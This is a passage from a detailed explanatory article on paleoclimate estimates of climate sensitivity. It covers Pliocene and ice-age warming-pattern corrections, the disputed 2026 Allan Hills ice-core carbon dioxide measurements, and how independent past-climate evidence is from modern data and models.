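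In the Pliocene, the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic warmed especially strongly. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) found both features in every reconstruction it examined. Models run with only doubled carbon dioxide show them less strongly.

### What shaped the Pliocene pattern

The forcing from carbon dioxide is fairly even around the globe, whereas ice sheets, mountains and forests change the energy balance in particular places. They also redirect winds and ocean currents, so they can alter sea temperatures far away.

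The loss of ice in West Antarctica during the Pliocene exposed darker surfaces and lowered the land's elevation. In climate models, these changes alter the circulation of the Southern Ocean and warm it. Tierney and colleagues point out that, relative to the global average, the Pliocene warmed about as much near the South Pole as near the North Pole. Projections for this century show much more warming in the Arctic than in the Antarctic, because most of the Antarctic ice sheet will remain.

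The extra warmth in the North Atlantic probably had several causes. Greenland's smaller ice sheet changed the large, standing bends in the winds around the Northern Hemisphere, and forests covered more of the far north. Many models also assume that the Bering Strait and the channels through the Canadian Arctic were closed. That would have kept fresh water from the Pacific out of the Atlantic, strengthening the currents that carry heat north. But some geological evidence suggests that the Bering Strait was already open. When Tierney and colleagues used only simulations with the straits open, the proxies still produced a warm North Atlantic. That finding therefore does not depend on assuming the straits were closed, though the explanation for the warmth might.

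The correction depends on attributing the pattern to these changes in land and ice rather than to carbon dioxide itself. Modellers can test this by changing only carbon dioxide in one simulation and only the land and ice in another, and Cooper and colleagues rely on several such experiments. But the Southern Ocean responds so slowly that in long simulations it is still warming thousands of years after carbon dioxide has doubled, and nobody knows exactly what its final pattern would be. Some of the Pliocene's southern warmth could therefore be a slow effect of carbon dioxide itself.

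Cooper and colleagues answer that carbon dioxide was lower for thousands of years during the last ice age, yet reconstructions show no matching extra cooling in the Southern Ocean. This is reasonable evidence against a large slow effect, but it assumes that the ocean responds to cooling much as it does to warming.

### Measuring the difference in feedbacks

To measure the pattern effect, Cooper and colleagues ran five models of the atmosphere, setting the sea temperatures and sea ice themselves. They ran each model first with pre-industrial seas, then with the warming pattern that other models predict for doubled carbon dioxide, and then with reconstructed Pliocene patterns. Greenhouse gases and ice sheets stayed the same throughout, so ΔF was zero and any change in the energy balance had to come from the change in surface temperature. λ is therefore ΔN/ΔT.

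Results for one of the models, CAM5, appear in Cooper and colleagues' supplement. With plioDA's Pliocene seas, the simulated planet was 3.98 °C warmer and lost 1.90 W/m² more than it gained:

λ(Pliocene) = −1.90/3.98 = −0.48 W/m² per °C

With the pattern for doubled carbon dioxide, it was 3.21 °C warmer and lost 3.07 W/m²:

λ(2×CO2) = −3.07/3.21 = −0.96 W/m² per °C

The correction is the second value minus the first, or −0.48. It is negative because the climate is more stable under carbon dioxide alone than it was in the Pliocene.

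The team ran 23 simulations with Pliocene seas, and 22 of them gave a negative correction. The exception used an extreme version of plioDA. Weighting the models and reconstructions equally, Cooper and colleagues estimated the correction at −0.37 ± 0.32 W/m² per °C (one standard deviation). Most of the difference came from low clouds outside the tropics.

The sign of the correction is much more certain than its size. The table gives the five-model average for each of the three reconstructions that all the models used. The last column applies each average to the simple energy budget below, with 4.1 °C of warming in every case.

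| Reconstruction of Pliocene seas | Average correction (W/m² per °C) | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| plioDA, all simulations | −0.48 | 2.8 °C |
| Annan and colleagues | −0.29 | 3.2 °C |
| plioDA, standard Pliocene simulations only | −0.12 | 3.7 °C |

The full version of plioDA also includes 21 simulations in which modellers deliberately altered the clouds to reproduce the small temperature contrasts of the Pliocene. Without those simulations, the correction shrinks by three quarters. There is a good reason to include them, since they widen the range of climates available to match the proxies, but the result depends on that choice. The correction also depends on regional details, and Annan and colleagues caution that such details in their own map come largely from models and may be unreliable.

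Three of the five models are also successive versions of the same American model, so the five are not entirely separate. Even so, their average corrections differ substantially, ranging from −0.15 to −0.43.

### The Pliocene energy budget

Cooper and colleagues use 375 ppm for Pliocene carbon dioxide, a figure that is now in dispute. Relative to the preindustrial level of 284 ppm, this is 0.40 of a doubling and gives a forcing of 1.6 W/m². Methane and nitrous oxide add an estimated 40 percent, bringing the total greenhouse gas forcing to about 2.2 W/m².

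The forcing from ice, vegetation and the shape of the land is harder to estimate. Sherwood and colleagues had assumed that it added half as much again as the greenhouse gases. Dvorak, Armour and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Pliocene climate forcing, sea-surface temperature patterns, and implications for modern-day climate sensitivity*, instead calculated it from climate simulations, and Cooper and colleagues adopt their value of 1.7 W/m², with an uncertainty of ±1.0. The total is then 3.9 W/m². With ΔN at zero and 4.1 °C of warming:

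λ(Pliocene) = −3.9/4.1 = −0.95 W/m² per °C

ECS without the correction = 4.0/0.95 = 4.2 °C

Adding the correction of −0.37 gives the feedback for carbon dioxide alone:

λ(2×CO2) = −0.95 − 0.37 = −1.32 W/m² per °C

ECS with the correction = 4.0/1.32 = 3.0 °C

The correction lowers the estimate by more than a degree, but it is quite uncertain. Corrections one standard deviation above and below the central value (−0.05 and −0.69) would give sensitivities of 4.0 and 2.4 °C.

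The corrected budget also changes the explanation of the Pliocene's warmth. With λ at −1.32, greenhouse gases would account for about 1.7 °C of the 4.1 °C of warming. The other 2.4 °C would come from changes in land and ice, even though those changes supplied less than half of the forcing.

Cooper and colleagues' published values for the Pliocene evidence are lower than the simple results, at 3.7 °C without the correction and 2.7 °C with it. Part of the gap comes from the 6 percent difference between full equilibrium and the 150-year measure of sensitivity. Multiplying λ by 1.06 to allow for this difference lowers the simple results to about 4.0 and 2.9 °C.

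The rest of the gap comes from uncertainty in the inputs. The published values are the sensitivities that would make the reconstructed warming most probable. If sensitivity is high, a small error in the forcing changes the temperature a lot, so the calculation gives a wide range of possible Pliocene temperatures. Any one value in that range, including a warming of 4.1 °C, is less probable. At a somewhat lower sensitivity, the range is narrower and 4.1 °C is still near its centre, so the best fit shifts downwards.

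Even with the correction, the Pliocene alone can't rule out a very high sensitivity. If every value from 0 to 20 °C is considered equally likely at the outset, the corrected Pliocene evidence gives a median of 3.8 °C and a 90 percent range of 1.9 to 12.9 °C. The correction lowers the median from 4.7 °C but raises the top of the range from 11.2 °C, because it adds its own uncertainty. The Pliocene evidence is much more informative when combined with other evidence.

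### The same correction for the ice age

Ice sheets also shaped where the planet cooled at the Last Glacial Maximum. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) ran four reconstructions of the glacial ocean through the same kind of test. All four had unusually strong cooling in the North Pacific and North Atlantic, greatest near 40° north. The high, bright ice over North America had changed the winds, and the colder seas gained reflective low cloud, which cooled the planet further.

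The glacial correction was −0.37 ± 0.23 W/m² per °C, the same central value as the later Pliocene one. It replaces Sherwood and colleagues' adjustment for the colder climate, which had worked in the opposite direction. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the cold, the 2024 team repeated some simulations with the temperature changes scaled down to an average of half a degree, which kept the pattern but removed nearly all of the overall cooling. The cold itself seemed to make feedbacks somewhat more stabilizing, but the pattern had a larger effect in the other direction.

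For 6 °C of glacial cooling, Sherwood and colleagues' method gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. The new correction changes the calculation to:

λ(2×CO2) = 1.06 × (−1.41 − 0.37) = −1.88 W/m² per °C

ECS = 4.0/1.88 = 2.1 °C

With the uncertainties included, the glacial estimate has a median of 2.4 °C and a 66 percent range of 1.7 to 3.5 °C. The correction matters for higher estimates too, since adding −0.37 to the λ in Hansen and colleagues' glacial budget would reduce its sensitivity from 4.9 to 3.4 °C.

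### The combined estimate

Cooper and colleagues then followed Sherwood and colleagues' method to combine the corrected evidence from the two past climates with the thermometer record and the evidence from physical processes. The table shows how the result changes at each stage.

| Evidence used | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' original inputs | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
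| New past temperatures and Pliocene forcing, no pattern correction | 3.4 °C | 2.8–4.3 °C | 2.5–5.2 °C |
| Correction for the Pliocene only | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Correction for the Last Glacial Maximum only | 3.0 °C | 2.6–3.7 °C | 2.3–4.4 °C |
| Both corrections | 2.8 °C | 2.4–3.4 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |

The new temperatures alone would have raised the estimate, because a warmer Pliocene and a colder ice age both imply a more sensitive climate. The pattern corrections more than cancel that increase. They affect the upper end most, where the 90 percent limit falls from 5.2 to 4.0 °C.

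The two corrections share atmosphere models and some reconstruction methods, so an error in one could well appear in the other. Cooper and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.56 between them and included it in the calculation, but leaving it out changed the results by less than 0.1 °C. The starting assumption about sensitivity matters more. The results in the table are based on treating all values of λ as equally likely. Treating all values of sensitivity as equally likely instead gives a median of 3.1 °C and a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.6 °C, so an upper limit of 4.0 °C is less firm than it appears.

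The corrections change projections for this century less than they change the sensitivity. Under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, SSP2-4.5, the updated temperatures without pattern corrections imply 2.7 °C of warming by 2081–2100, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. Both corrections together lower this to 2.5 °C, with a range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. A change in eventual warming has a limited effect on the forecast because the ocean will still be taking up heat by then, and because the simple climate model behind these figures has to match the warming that thermometers have already recorded.

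Better data from the Southern Ocean could change the estimate. Few Pliocene proxy records come from there, and Cooper and colleagues identify uncertainty about how much it warmed as a large source of the spread in their correction. If the region warmed less than reconstructed, the correction should be smaller and the sensitivity higher.

The forecasts also assume that the ice sheets survive this century. If the West Antarctic ice sheet later collapsed, the Southern Ocean could begin to warm and lose low cloud as it did in the Pliocene. Climate sensitivity is defined with the ice sheets fixed, so it would still be about 2.8 °C, but the planet would warm by more than that figure implies.

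## A conflict between archives over carbon dioxide three million years ago

The Pliocene energy budget uses an assumed carbon dioxide level of 375 ppm, which measurements from very old Antarctic ice have now put in doubt. In March 2026, *Nature* published two papers on ice up to about three million years old from the Allan Hills, near the edge of the East Antarctic ice sheet. In one, *Broadly stable atmospheric CO2 and CH4 levels over the past 3 million years*, a team led by Julia Marks-Peterson measured greenhouse gases in air trapped in the ice. According to *Nature*'s press release, carbon dioxide fell by only about 20 ppm between 2.9 and 1.2 million years ago, then held steady until 0.8 million years ago. Methane did not change significantly. *Greenhouse gases NOT to blame for prehistoric climate change*, a report by Gibson and Johnston (2026) for the British channel GB News, gives the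 starting carbon dioxide level as about 250 ppm.

The ocean cooled markedly over the same period. *Global ocean heat content over the past 3 million years*, by a team led by Sarah Shackleton, used the ratio of xenon to krypton in the same ice to track the average temperature of the whole ocean, including the deep water. As water cools, xenon's solubility rises more than krypton's, so a colder ocean leaves relatively less xenon in the air. The ratio shows a pronounced cooling about 2.7 million years ago, around the time large ice sheets began to form in the Northern Hemisphere, and steady temperatures from 1.2 to 0.8 million years ago. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *The Puzzling Pleistocene*, a post on RealClimate, puts the ocean's total cooling at about 2 °C and expects that the surface cooled more.

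### How blue ice keeps old air

At the Allan Hills, constant wind strips away the snow, leaving bare ice that looks blue, and wears down the surface. A rock peak also blocks the flow of ice. *Ice core evidence for atmospheric oxygen decline since the Mid-Pleistocene transition* adds that a steep slope in the buried rock and a cold glacier bed slow the flow further. Very old ice therefore survives within 200 metres of the surface.

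The flow that preserved the ice also bent and mixed it, so depth doesn't reliably indicate age. Researchers instead date each piece by the argon in its trapped air. Potassium-40 in rocks decays to argon-40, which leaks into the atmosphere and builds up, so older air contains less of it. The dates have an uncertainty of about 11 percent. For ice three million years old, that is about 330,000 years, which is longer than the Pliocene's warm interval.

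In *Fidelity and stratigraphy of the Antarctic Allan Hills old ice archive* (2026), Hudak, Banerjee and colleagues tested how much of the climate signal survives in the ice. They melted the upper parts of two cores continuously and measured methane, dust and water isotopes. In one core, ice about 619,000 years old lay between layers about 393,000 and 399,000 years old, probably because of a fold. Mixing is harder to detect, because equal parts of ice 200,000 and 800,000 years old would appear to be 500,000 years old and show a climate that never existed at that date.

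Some samples, which researchers call short snapshots, still preserve part of the difference between cold and warm periods. Others average over one or more complete glacial cycles, including all those from below 140 metres in one of the cores that Marks-Peterson's team used. ScienceAlert's *Greenhouse Gases Haven't Always Been The Driving Force of Earth's Climate* quotes Shackleton as saying in a podcast that the balance of glacial and interglacial ice in these averages is still an open question.

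The average probably overrepresents warm periods, because more snow fell then. In the two cores that Hudak and colleagues studied, 69 and 67 percent of the methane values were at or above the median for Dome C. Air leaking in at the laboratory or microbes in the ice could have raised some of those values, but 59 and 63 percent of the oxygen isotope values were also on the warm side.

This bias could hide a trend if it changed over time, and it may have, because glacial cycles changed considerably over three million years. Suppose air from cold and warm periods differed by 80 ppm. If ice from warm periods made up three quarters of a sample instead of half, the average would be 20 ppm too high, which is as large as the entire decline measured in the ice.

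The oldest ice has also gained carbon dioxide from the glacier bed. In a conference abstract, Marks Peterson, Shackleton and colleagues (2024) reported that Pliocene samples contained ancient air mixed with carbon dioxide from organic matter decaying there. They used carbon isotopes to separate the two and estimated that the atmosphere held less than 350 ppm of carbon dioxide about 3.1 million years ago. This is only an upper limit, but it dates from within the warm interval.

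Both of these known errors make carbon dioxide look too high. They can't explain why the ice gives lower values than other archives.

### What the sediments give

The best-known estimates of Pliocene carbon dioxide come from boron isotopes in shells, and they are higher than those from ice. The University of Bristol reported that a 2015 boron study estimated 350 to 400 ppm. According to a passage from Marks-Peterson's paper, quoted by a reader under Schmidt's post, the ice values are systematically lower than those from boron but similar to those from alkenones, the algal molecules also used to estimate temperature.

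Rae, Nuber and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous CO2 reconstruction across the MPT from boron isotopes*, found excellent agreement between boron-based CO2 estimates and ice cores in the younger parts of their sediment records. Further back, the boron method depends on less certain assumptions about seawater chemistry. Fischer and colleagues also warn that marine proxies have trouble resolving changes smaller than about 20 ppm, so they could miss the decline recorded in the ice.

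Some sediment records also give low values. A 2009 boron study had already found fairly stable carbon dioxide over the past 2.1 million years, with peaks averaging 280 ppm, as Scientific American reported in *Stable ancient atmosphere underscores current greenhouse spike*. Da, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Low CO2 levels of the entire Pleistocene epoch*, used carbonate in ancient Chinese soils and found less than 300 ppm between 2.6 and 0.9 million years ago. So there is fairly good evidence that average levels were low after about 2.6 million years ago, but much less evidence for the warm Pliocene before that.

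Researchers can use the new continuous core from Beyond EPICA to check only the younger end of the blue-ice record. Its preliminary data for that period also show little long-term change, and they include the glacial swings that the blue ice has mostly lost. Shackleton told Eos, in *New lessons from old ice*, that continuous Antarctic ice may not go back further than 1.5 million years. The Allan Hills have yielded ice as old as six million years, but Hudak and colleagues found that the sites with the oldest ice preserve the least of the glacial cycles.

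### An argument for high carbon dioxide

A few weeks before the *Nature* papers appeared, Köhler and Clark, in *Constraints on Past CO2 and Climate Sensitivity* (2026), argued from the energy balance that carbon dioxide had been high. They used new reconstructions by Clark and others of temperature and sea level over the past 4.5 million years. In these, sea level during cold phases between 2.5 and 1 million years ago fell about as low as at the Last Glacial Maximum. Yet global temperature in those phases was at most about half as far below pre-industrial as at the Last Glacial Maximum, and some early ones were warmer than pre-industrial. Ice sheets large enough to lower the sea that far would have reflected a lot of sunlight, so something must have offset their cooling effect.

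To see whether carbon dioxide could have done so, Köhler and Clark ran a carbon-cycle model with low, intermediate and high carbon dioxide levels, set by changing the assumed volcanic emissions and rock weathering. For each thousand-year interval, they compared the temperature with the combined forcing from carbon dioxide and ice, both relative to pre-industrial conditions. A warmer planet with a negative forcing, or a colder one with a positive forcing, suggests that something is wrong or missing. The table shows how often these mismatches occurred over four million years, including in results with older reconstructions, in which the early ice sheets were smaller.

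| Carbon dioxide scenario | Mismatches, new reconstructions | Mismatches, older reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Low (mostly below 300 ppm 2–4 million years ago) | 44% | 4% |
| Intermediate | 38% | 20% |
| High (300–450 ppm before 2 million years ago) | 32% | 32% |

The high scenario fits the new reconstructions best, but it still fails almost a third of the time. The older reconstructions fit low carbon dioxide far better. The argument therefore shows that large early ice sheets and high carbon dioxide go together, but it can't establish either alone. If the Allan Hills values are right, they are evidence against the new sea-level curve. Köhler and Clark have separate evidence for large early ice sheets, including signs that ice in North America reached south to 39° north.

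From the high scenario they calculated the warming per unit of forcing, S:

S = ΔT/[(1 + α) × ΔF(CO2) + ΔF(ice)]

Here α allows for methane, nitrous oxide, vegetation and dust. Köhler and Clark set it at 1.66, so every 1 W/m² of forcing from carbon dioxide comes with another 1.66 W/m² from these other factors. S is then 0.48 to 0.51 °C per W/m². Multiplying S by 3.71 W/m², their forcing for doubled carbon dioxide, gives a climate sensitivity of 1.8 to 1.9 °C, just below the 90 percent range from Cooper and colleagues' combined estimate.

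That result depends heavily on α. Without it, S would be 0.8 and the sensitivity 3.0 °C. Köhler and Clark took α from the last 800,000 years and assumed it also held earlier. If average methane barely changed, as the blue ice indicates, α is probably too large for the long-term trend. They also assumed that a watt per square metre from ice has the same effect as one from carbon dioxide. If ice has only 45 percent of the effect, as it does in one model, the sensitivity rises to 2.3 °C. Including the pattern correction, which they left out, would instead lower their result to about 1.5 or 1.6 °C, using a value of −0.4 W/m² per °C. They give no error range, and 1.8 to 1.9 °C is best read as the sensitivity if carbon dioxide was high and the new reconstructions are right.

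### What a lower level does to the Pliocene estimate

Lower carbon dioxide has the opposite effect on sensitivity, because a smaller forcing then has to explain the same warmth. Replacing 375 ppm with 300 ppm in the simple Pliocene budget, and leaving everything else alone, gives:

ΔF = 1.4 × 4.0 × log₂(300/284) + 1.7 = 2.14 W/m²

λ(2×CO2) = −2.14/4.1 − 0.37 = −0.89 W/m² per °C

ECS = 4.0/0.89 = 4.5 °C

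The factor of 1.4 covers methane and nitrous oxide, the 1.7 covers land and ice, and the −0.37 is the pattern correction. Like the other values in this table, the 4.5 °C comes from changing one number in a simple calculation, and it is not a published estimate.

| Pliocene carbon dioxide | Total forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity with pattern correction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ppm | 4.5 | 2.7 °C |
| 375 ppm | 3.9 | 3.0 °C |
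| 350 ppm | 3.4 | 3.3 °C |
| 300 ppm | 2.1 | 4.5 °C |

The difference between 375 and 300 ppm changes the sensitivity estimate more than the pattern correction does, which lowered it from 4.2 to 3.0 °C at 375 ppm. Methane has a smaller effect. Keeping carbon dioxide at 375 ppm but removing the allowance for the other two gases would raise the estimate to 3.4 °C.

The Allan Hills average should not be used directly in this budget, because the ice averages over cold and warm phases, while the budget describes a warm interval that ended about 100,000 years before the published carbon dioxide trend begins. If carbon dioxide at the time varied by 100 ppm between cold and warm phases, as in the largest recent cycles, an average of 250 ppm would allow warm phases of about 300 ppm. Smaller swings would mean lower peaks. A warm-phase level of 375 ppm is hard to reconcile with that average, but carbon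 dioxide could have fallen before 2.9 million years ago, and the dating error is easily large enough to allow for that.

At 300 ppm, changes in land and ice would supply four fifths of the forcing, so the ±1.0 W/m² uncertainty in their contribution matters much more. That uncertainty alone gives a sensitivity range of 3.5 to 6.2 °C. If the Pliocene was 3 °C warmer than pre-industrial times rather than 4.1 °C, the sensitivity would be 3.7 °C. The combined estimate from all lines of evidence would rise by less than the Pliocene estimate, because the carbon dioxide level at the Last Glacial Maximum comes from well-tested ice cores and isn't in dispute.

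### How climate scientists read the papers

Schmidt calculates that a fall of 20 to 30 ppm in carbon dioxide would reduce the forcing by about 0.45 to 0.7 W/m² and cool the surface by around 1 °C. A climate sensitivity of 3 °C would give only 0.3 to 0.5 °C of cooling, so his figure presumably includes slow responses such as growing ice sheets. Even 1 °C is too little to explain the cooling he infers. He lists three possible explanations, which are an error in the measurements, an unusually sensitive climate at that time, and some other driver such as volcanoes or dust. He considers none of them clearly the best.

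In a commentary that *Nature* published with the papers, the British ice-core scientist Eric Wolff concludes, according to ScienceAlert, that either ice sheets were "exquisitely sensitive" to tiny changes in carbon dioxide or something else drove the changes. Schmidt reads Wolff as favouring the ocean as the driver and suspects that this reverses cause and effect. Shackleton's team attributes the different trends at the surface and in the whole ocean to changes in where deep water forms and rises. Such changes could cool the deep sea, but they could cool the surface worldwide only if they also altered the planet's energy balance, for instance through sea ice or clouds.

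In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on links between ancient climate shifts*, the Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert similarly argues that ocean heat is itself a measure of the climate, so a third factor could have both cooled the ocean and built the ice sheets. He thinks the data appear to rule out a long decline in carbon dioxide as the cause of the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, unless the climate is extremely sensitive. Carbon dioxide could still explain the earlier onset of northern ice ages, as a delayed response to a fall before the record begins. He finds it worrying that the climate can change so much for reasons nobody understands.

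Carrie Lear of Cardiff University, in the same collection, reads the papers as evidence that small changes can push ice sheets past a threshold. That would explain how a minor decline in carbon dioxide could have large effects, though the papers don't demonstrate a threshold. She also says the work doesn't change our understanding of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. The basic physics is unaffected, but the estimate of that response from the Pliocene would change if the warm interval turned out to have had 300 ppm of carbon dioxide.

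### Whether the ice clears carbon dioxide

Some commentators drew a much broader conclusion. Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, told GB News that the results "show CO2 is not the control knob of the climate". Toby Young, whose website the Daily Sceptic covered the research, said the results seriously undermine the idea that changes in carbon dioxide cause climate change, because the gas stayed roughly stable while temperatures fluctuated wildly.

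Young compares an averaged record of carbon dioxide with a temperature record that still shows individual swings. Averaging over several ice ages would smooth out any rise and fall in carbon dioxide that accompanied them. Where continuous ice preserves the individual cycles, carbon dioxide rises and falls with Antarctic temperature.

Koonin has a better case if he limits his claim to the long cooling between 2.9 and 1.2 million years ago. Taken at face value, the ice record suggests that carbon dioxide was not the main direct cause of that cooling. But a cause that hardly changed in one period can still have a large effect when it does change. The ice shows how much carbon dioxide varied, while the effect of a given change has to be estimated from radiation physics and from periods when the gas changed a lot. The rise in carbon dioxide since 1750 has already added about 2.3 W/m², roughly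 five times the forcing from a change of 20 ppm.

Low Pliocene carbon dioxide would also count against the view that the climate responds weakly to the gas. At 300 ppm, the known forcings imply a sensitivity of 4.5 °C. Lowering that to 3.0 °C would require another 1.8 W/m² of Pliocene forcing from a source missing from the budget, and nobody has identified one.

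## How far paleoclimate evidence is free of modern data and models

The ice, shells and mud used in these estimates formed before humans could influence them. But inferring a temperature from a shell requires knowing how living shells respond to warmth, and inferring climate sensitivity from that temperature requires radiation physics and usually several climate models. Sherwood and colleagues conclude that no estimate of climate sensitivity is purely observational.

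Some early climatologists refused to use proxies. Robert DeCourcy Ward of Harvard, who became the first professor of climatology in the United States in 1910, trusted only instruments, according to a London Review of Books essay on Melissa Charenko's history *Climate by Proxy*. This limited him to the last few hundred years, and instrument records also require interpretation. Parker calls the modern record of global temperature a *data model*, a representation that researchers build by processing measurements.

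A paleoclimate record can depend on modern data and still be good evidence. But if an error in that data also distorts the estimate from thermometers, agreement between the record and that estimate is weaker evidence than it seems.

### From a shell to a temperature

The Pliocene estimate of climate sensitivity relies on modern data or models at nearly every step. One of its starting points is the magnesium in fossil shells, a temperature proxy that researchers calibrate on recent shells from water measured with a thermometer. Watkins (2024) explains in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity* that the instrumental readings act as a fixed standard, which the proxy extends to times without thermometers.

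Estimates of ancient temperatures depend partly on modern data, but a small error in thermometer readings would hardly affect them. Suppose a calibration uses seas whose temperatures span 25 °C, and the readings from the warmest water are 0.3 °C too high. The slope of the calibration would be wrong by about 1 percent, which would change an estimate of 4.1 °C for Pliocene warming by only 0.05 °C. If the same 0.3 °C error affected recent readings in the thermometer record, it would change the measured warming of about 1 °C by nearly a third.

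A more serious risk is that a calibration that works today fails for the distant past. In 1955 Cesare Emiliani applied an early oxygen-isotope calibration to fossil shells and concluded that equatorial seas had varied by up to 6 °C over the glacial cycles, as *stable isotopes in unstable times* recounts. Later work attributed much more of the isotope change to growing ice sheets, which had altered the isotope ratio of seawater. For extinct species, researchers also have to assume that the animals recorded temperature the same way their closest living equivalents do.

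A mercury thermometer measures temperature indirectly, through the expansion of mercury, much as a proxy such as a shell records it through chemistry. But the thermometer's maker can seal the mercury in glass, so that almost nothing except temperature affects it. A shell that has lain in mud for three million years had no such protection, so researchers have to estimate the other influences and correct for them, as they do for magnesium in Pliocene seawater.

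Watkins describes *proxy system models*, which simulate how a given climate would have affected the shell, tree or ice, and how later processes would have altered the trace it left. These models represent biology, chemistry and burial, so their errors don't affect the thermometer record.

### From scattered sites to a global average

Converting temperatures at scattered sites into a global average can take very little modelling. Sherwood and colleagues began with evidence that tropical seas were about 1.5 °C warmer in the Pliocene's warm phases. Tropical seas had changed by about half as much as the global average over the last 500,000 years, so the team doubled the figure to 3 °C. The method's weakness is that the ratio comes mostly from colder climates, and the researchers gave the result an uncertainty of ±1 °C.

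The newer figure of 4.1 °C comes from data assimilation, which relies much more on climate models. Researchers begin with a collection of simulated climates, called the *prior*, and adjust it to fit the proxies. Suppose the simulations make one site 3 °C warmer than before industrialization, with a spread of 2 °C, and a proxy there gives 5 °C with an error of 2 °C. The standard formula weighs the two by their uncertainties:

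New estimate = 3 + [2²/(2² + 2²)] × (5 − 3) = 4 °C

The method also adjusts estimates for places that have no proxies. If a distant region warms by 1.5 °C in the simulations for every degree at the proxy site, the method raises the region's estimate by 1.5 °C for every degree it adds at the site. With many proxies, the starting values matter less, but the simulated links between regions still largely determine the result wherever data are missing.

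Parker argues that researchers should judge a data model by its fitness for a particular use. In Parker's example, a list of yearly global temperatures with error ranges may be good enough to show that 2015 was hotter than 2000, but not to rank every year since 1880. By this standard, the Pliocene map is better evidence for the average warming than for the regional pattern. The average sea-surface warming nearly matches an estimate from alkenones that didn't use data assimilation, while the pattern depends heavily on which simulations go into the prior.

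### From temperature to sensitivity

The next step is to calculate the forcing, which for carbon dioxide relies mostly on well-tested physics of how the gas absorbs infrared. For the Last Glacial Maximum, the standard formula gives −2.16 W/m², and Sherwood and colleagues add only 5 percent to allow for adjustments in the lower atmosphere and at the surface. The carbon dioxide concentration is less certain for periods older than the ice cores, because the boron method relies on estimates of ancient seawater chemistry.

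Estimates of the forcing from ice sheets, vegetation and the shape of the land depend far more on climate models, which is one reason for their wide error range in the Pliocene budget.

The pattern correction comes entirely from atmosphere models that use reconstructed sea conditions. But for their pre-industrial baseline, Cooper and colleagues used the average climate of the last 4,000 years instead of thermometer records. Other researchers had reconstructed that climate by data assimilation. A final adjustment, 6 percent for slow warming, comes from only eight climate models.

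### Which errors the two records could share

The philosopher Martin Vezér (2015, *Aggregating Evidence in Climate Science*) counts two lines of evidence as relevantly independent if each supports the conclusion without relying on the same assumptions. The table applies this test to the inputs of the Pliocene and glacial estimates. The last column compares how an error in each input would affect those estimates and the estimate from thermometers.

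| Borrowed input | Does the thermometer-based estimate use it? | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of shells | It shares only the modern thermometers | Tiny for the ancient climates |
| Ancient seawater chemistry | No | Ancient climates only |
| Forcing from carbon dioxide | Yes | Opposite directions |
| Cooling by haze or dust | Partly, since the particles differ | Probably opposite directions |
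| Response of clouds to warming patterns | Yes | Opposite directions |
| Warming pattern expected from carbon dioxide | Yes | Same direction |

Sherwood and colleagues call an error "buffered" if it pushes two estimates in opposite directions, so that it partly cancels when the estimates are combined, and "reinforcing" if it pushes both the same way.

The forcing from carbon dioxide is a buffered case. Suppose it is really 10 percent stronger than researchers think, so that a doubling adds 4.4 W/m² instead of 4.0. With 5 °C of glacial cooling, and leaving the other forcings alone, the simple estimate of sensitivity rises:

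At 4.0 W/m²: 5 × 4.0/8.43 = 2.4 °C

At 4.4 W/m²: 5 × 4.4/8.66 = 2.5 °C

The modern estimate falls. Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, the planet warmed by 1.03 °C. Sherwood and colleagues put the total forcing at 1.83 W/m², including 1.73 from carbon dioxide, and the heat still entering the planet at 0.6 W/m². Without any pattern correction, this gives:

At 4.0 W/m²: 4.0 × 1.03/(1.83 − 0.6) = 3.3 °C

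At 4.4 W/m²: 4.4 × 1.03/(2.00 − 0.6) = 3.2 °C

The modern figure falls because the divisor grows faster than the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Subtracting the cooling from haze and the heat still entering the planet leaves a divisor of only 1.23 W/m², which is less than the forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A 10 percent increase in the carbon dioxide forcing therefore raises the divisor by about 14 percent. In the ice age, carbon dioxide, ice and dust all cooled the planet, so the same increase raises the total forcing by only about 3 percent.

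Errors in estimating how much airborne particles cool the planet should also partly cancel. If modern haze cools the planet less than researchers assume, the thermometer-based estimate is too high, but if ice-age dust also cooled it less, the glacial estimate is too low. The two kinds of particles differ and may not affect clouds in the same way, so Sherwood and colleagues tested extreme cases in which the two errors were completely linked, and the combined result changed only modestly.

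Sensitivity estimates from the thermometer record and from ancient climates both rely on atmosphere models to work out how clouds respond to patterns of warming. Correcting for this response raises the most likely sensitivity in the thermometer-based estimate from 2.5 to 3.8 °C, because recent warming has followed an unusually stabilizing pattern. The correction lowers the estimates from the Pliocene and the last ice age. If the models exaggerate the cloud response, the modern estimate is too high and the ancient ones are too low, so combining them removes part of the error.

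The expected warming pattern is harder to deal with. Climate models predict that the eastern Pacific will eventually warm as much as the western Pacific, but so far it has warmed less. Natural variation or the slow response of the ocean may explain the delay. Or carbon dioxide itself may favour warming in the west through a mechanism that the models lack. In that case, both the thermometer-based estimate and the one from physical processes are too high.

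Sherwood and colleagues tested the effect of this shared error on those two lines of evidence. Treating them as independent gave a combined 90 percent range of 2.2 to 6.9 °C, and allowing for the shared error widened it to 2.1 to 7.4 °C. The effect was small because most of the uncertainty in each line comes from other sources.

The newer pattern corrections probably extend this problem to past climates. Cooper and colleagues compare Pliocene feedbacks with those that models give for the warming pattern from doubled carbon dioxide. If the real pattern is more stabilizing than the modeled one, their correction is too small and the Pliocene estimate is also too high. When they tried patterns from several climate models, the final sensitivity changed by less than 0.1 °C. The choice of model therefore seems to matter little, but this test can't detect a fault that all the models share. Such a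 fault would mean that the true sensitivity is lower than the combined estimate.

The corrections for the two past climates can also share errors with each other, but their correlation of 0.56 hardly affects the combined estimate. One likely reason is that the Pliocene evidence alone is so imprecise, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 7.2 °C, that a partly shared error barely weakens it.

### Why varied methods help

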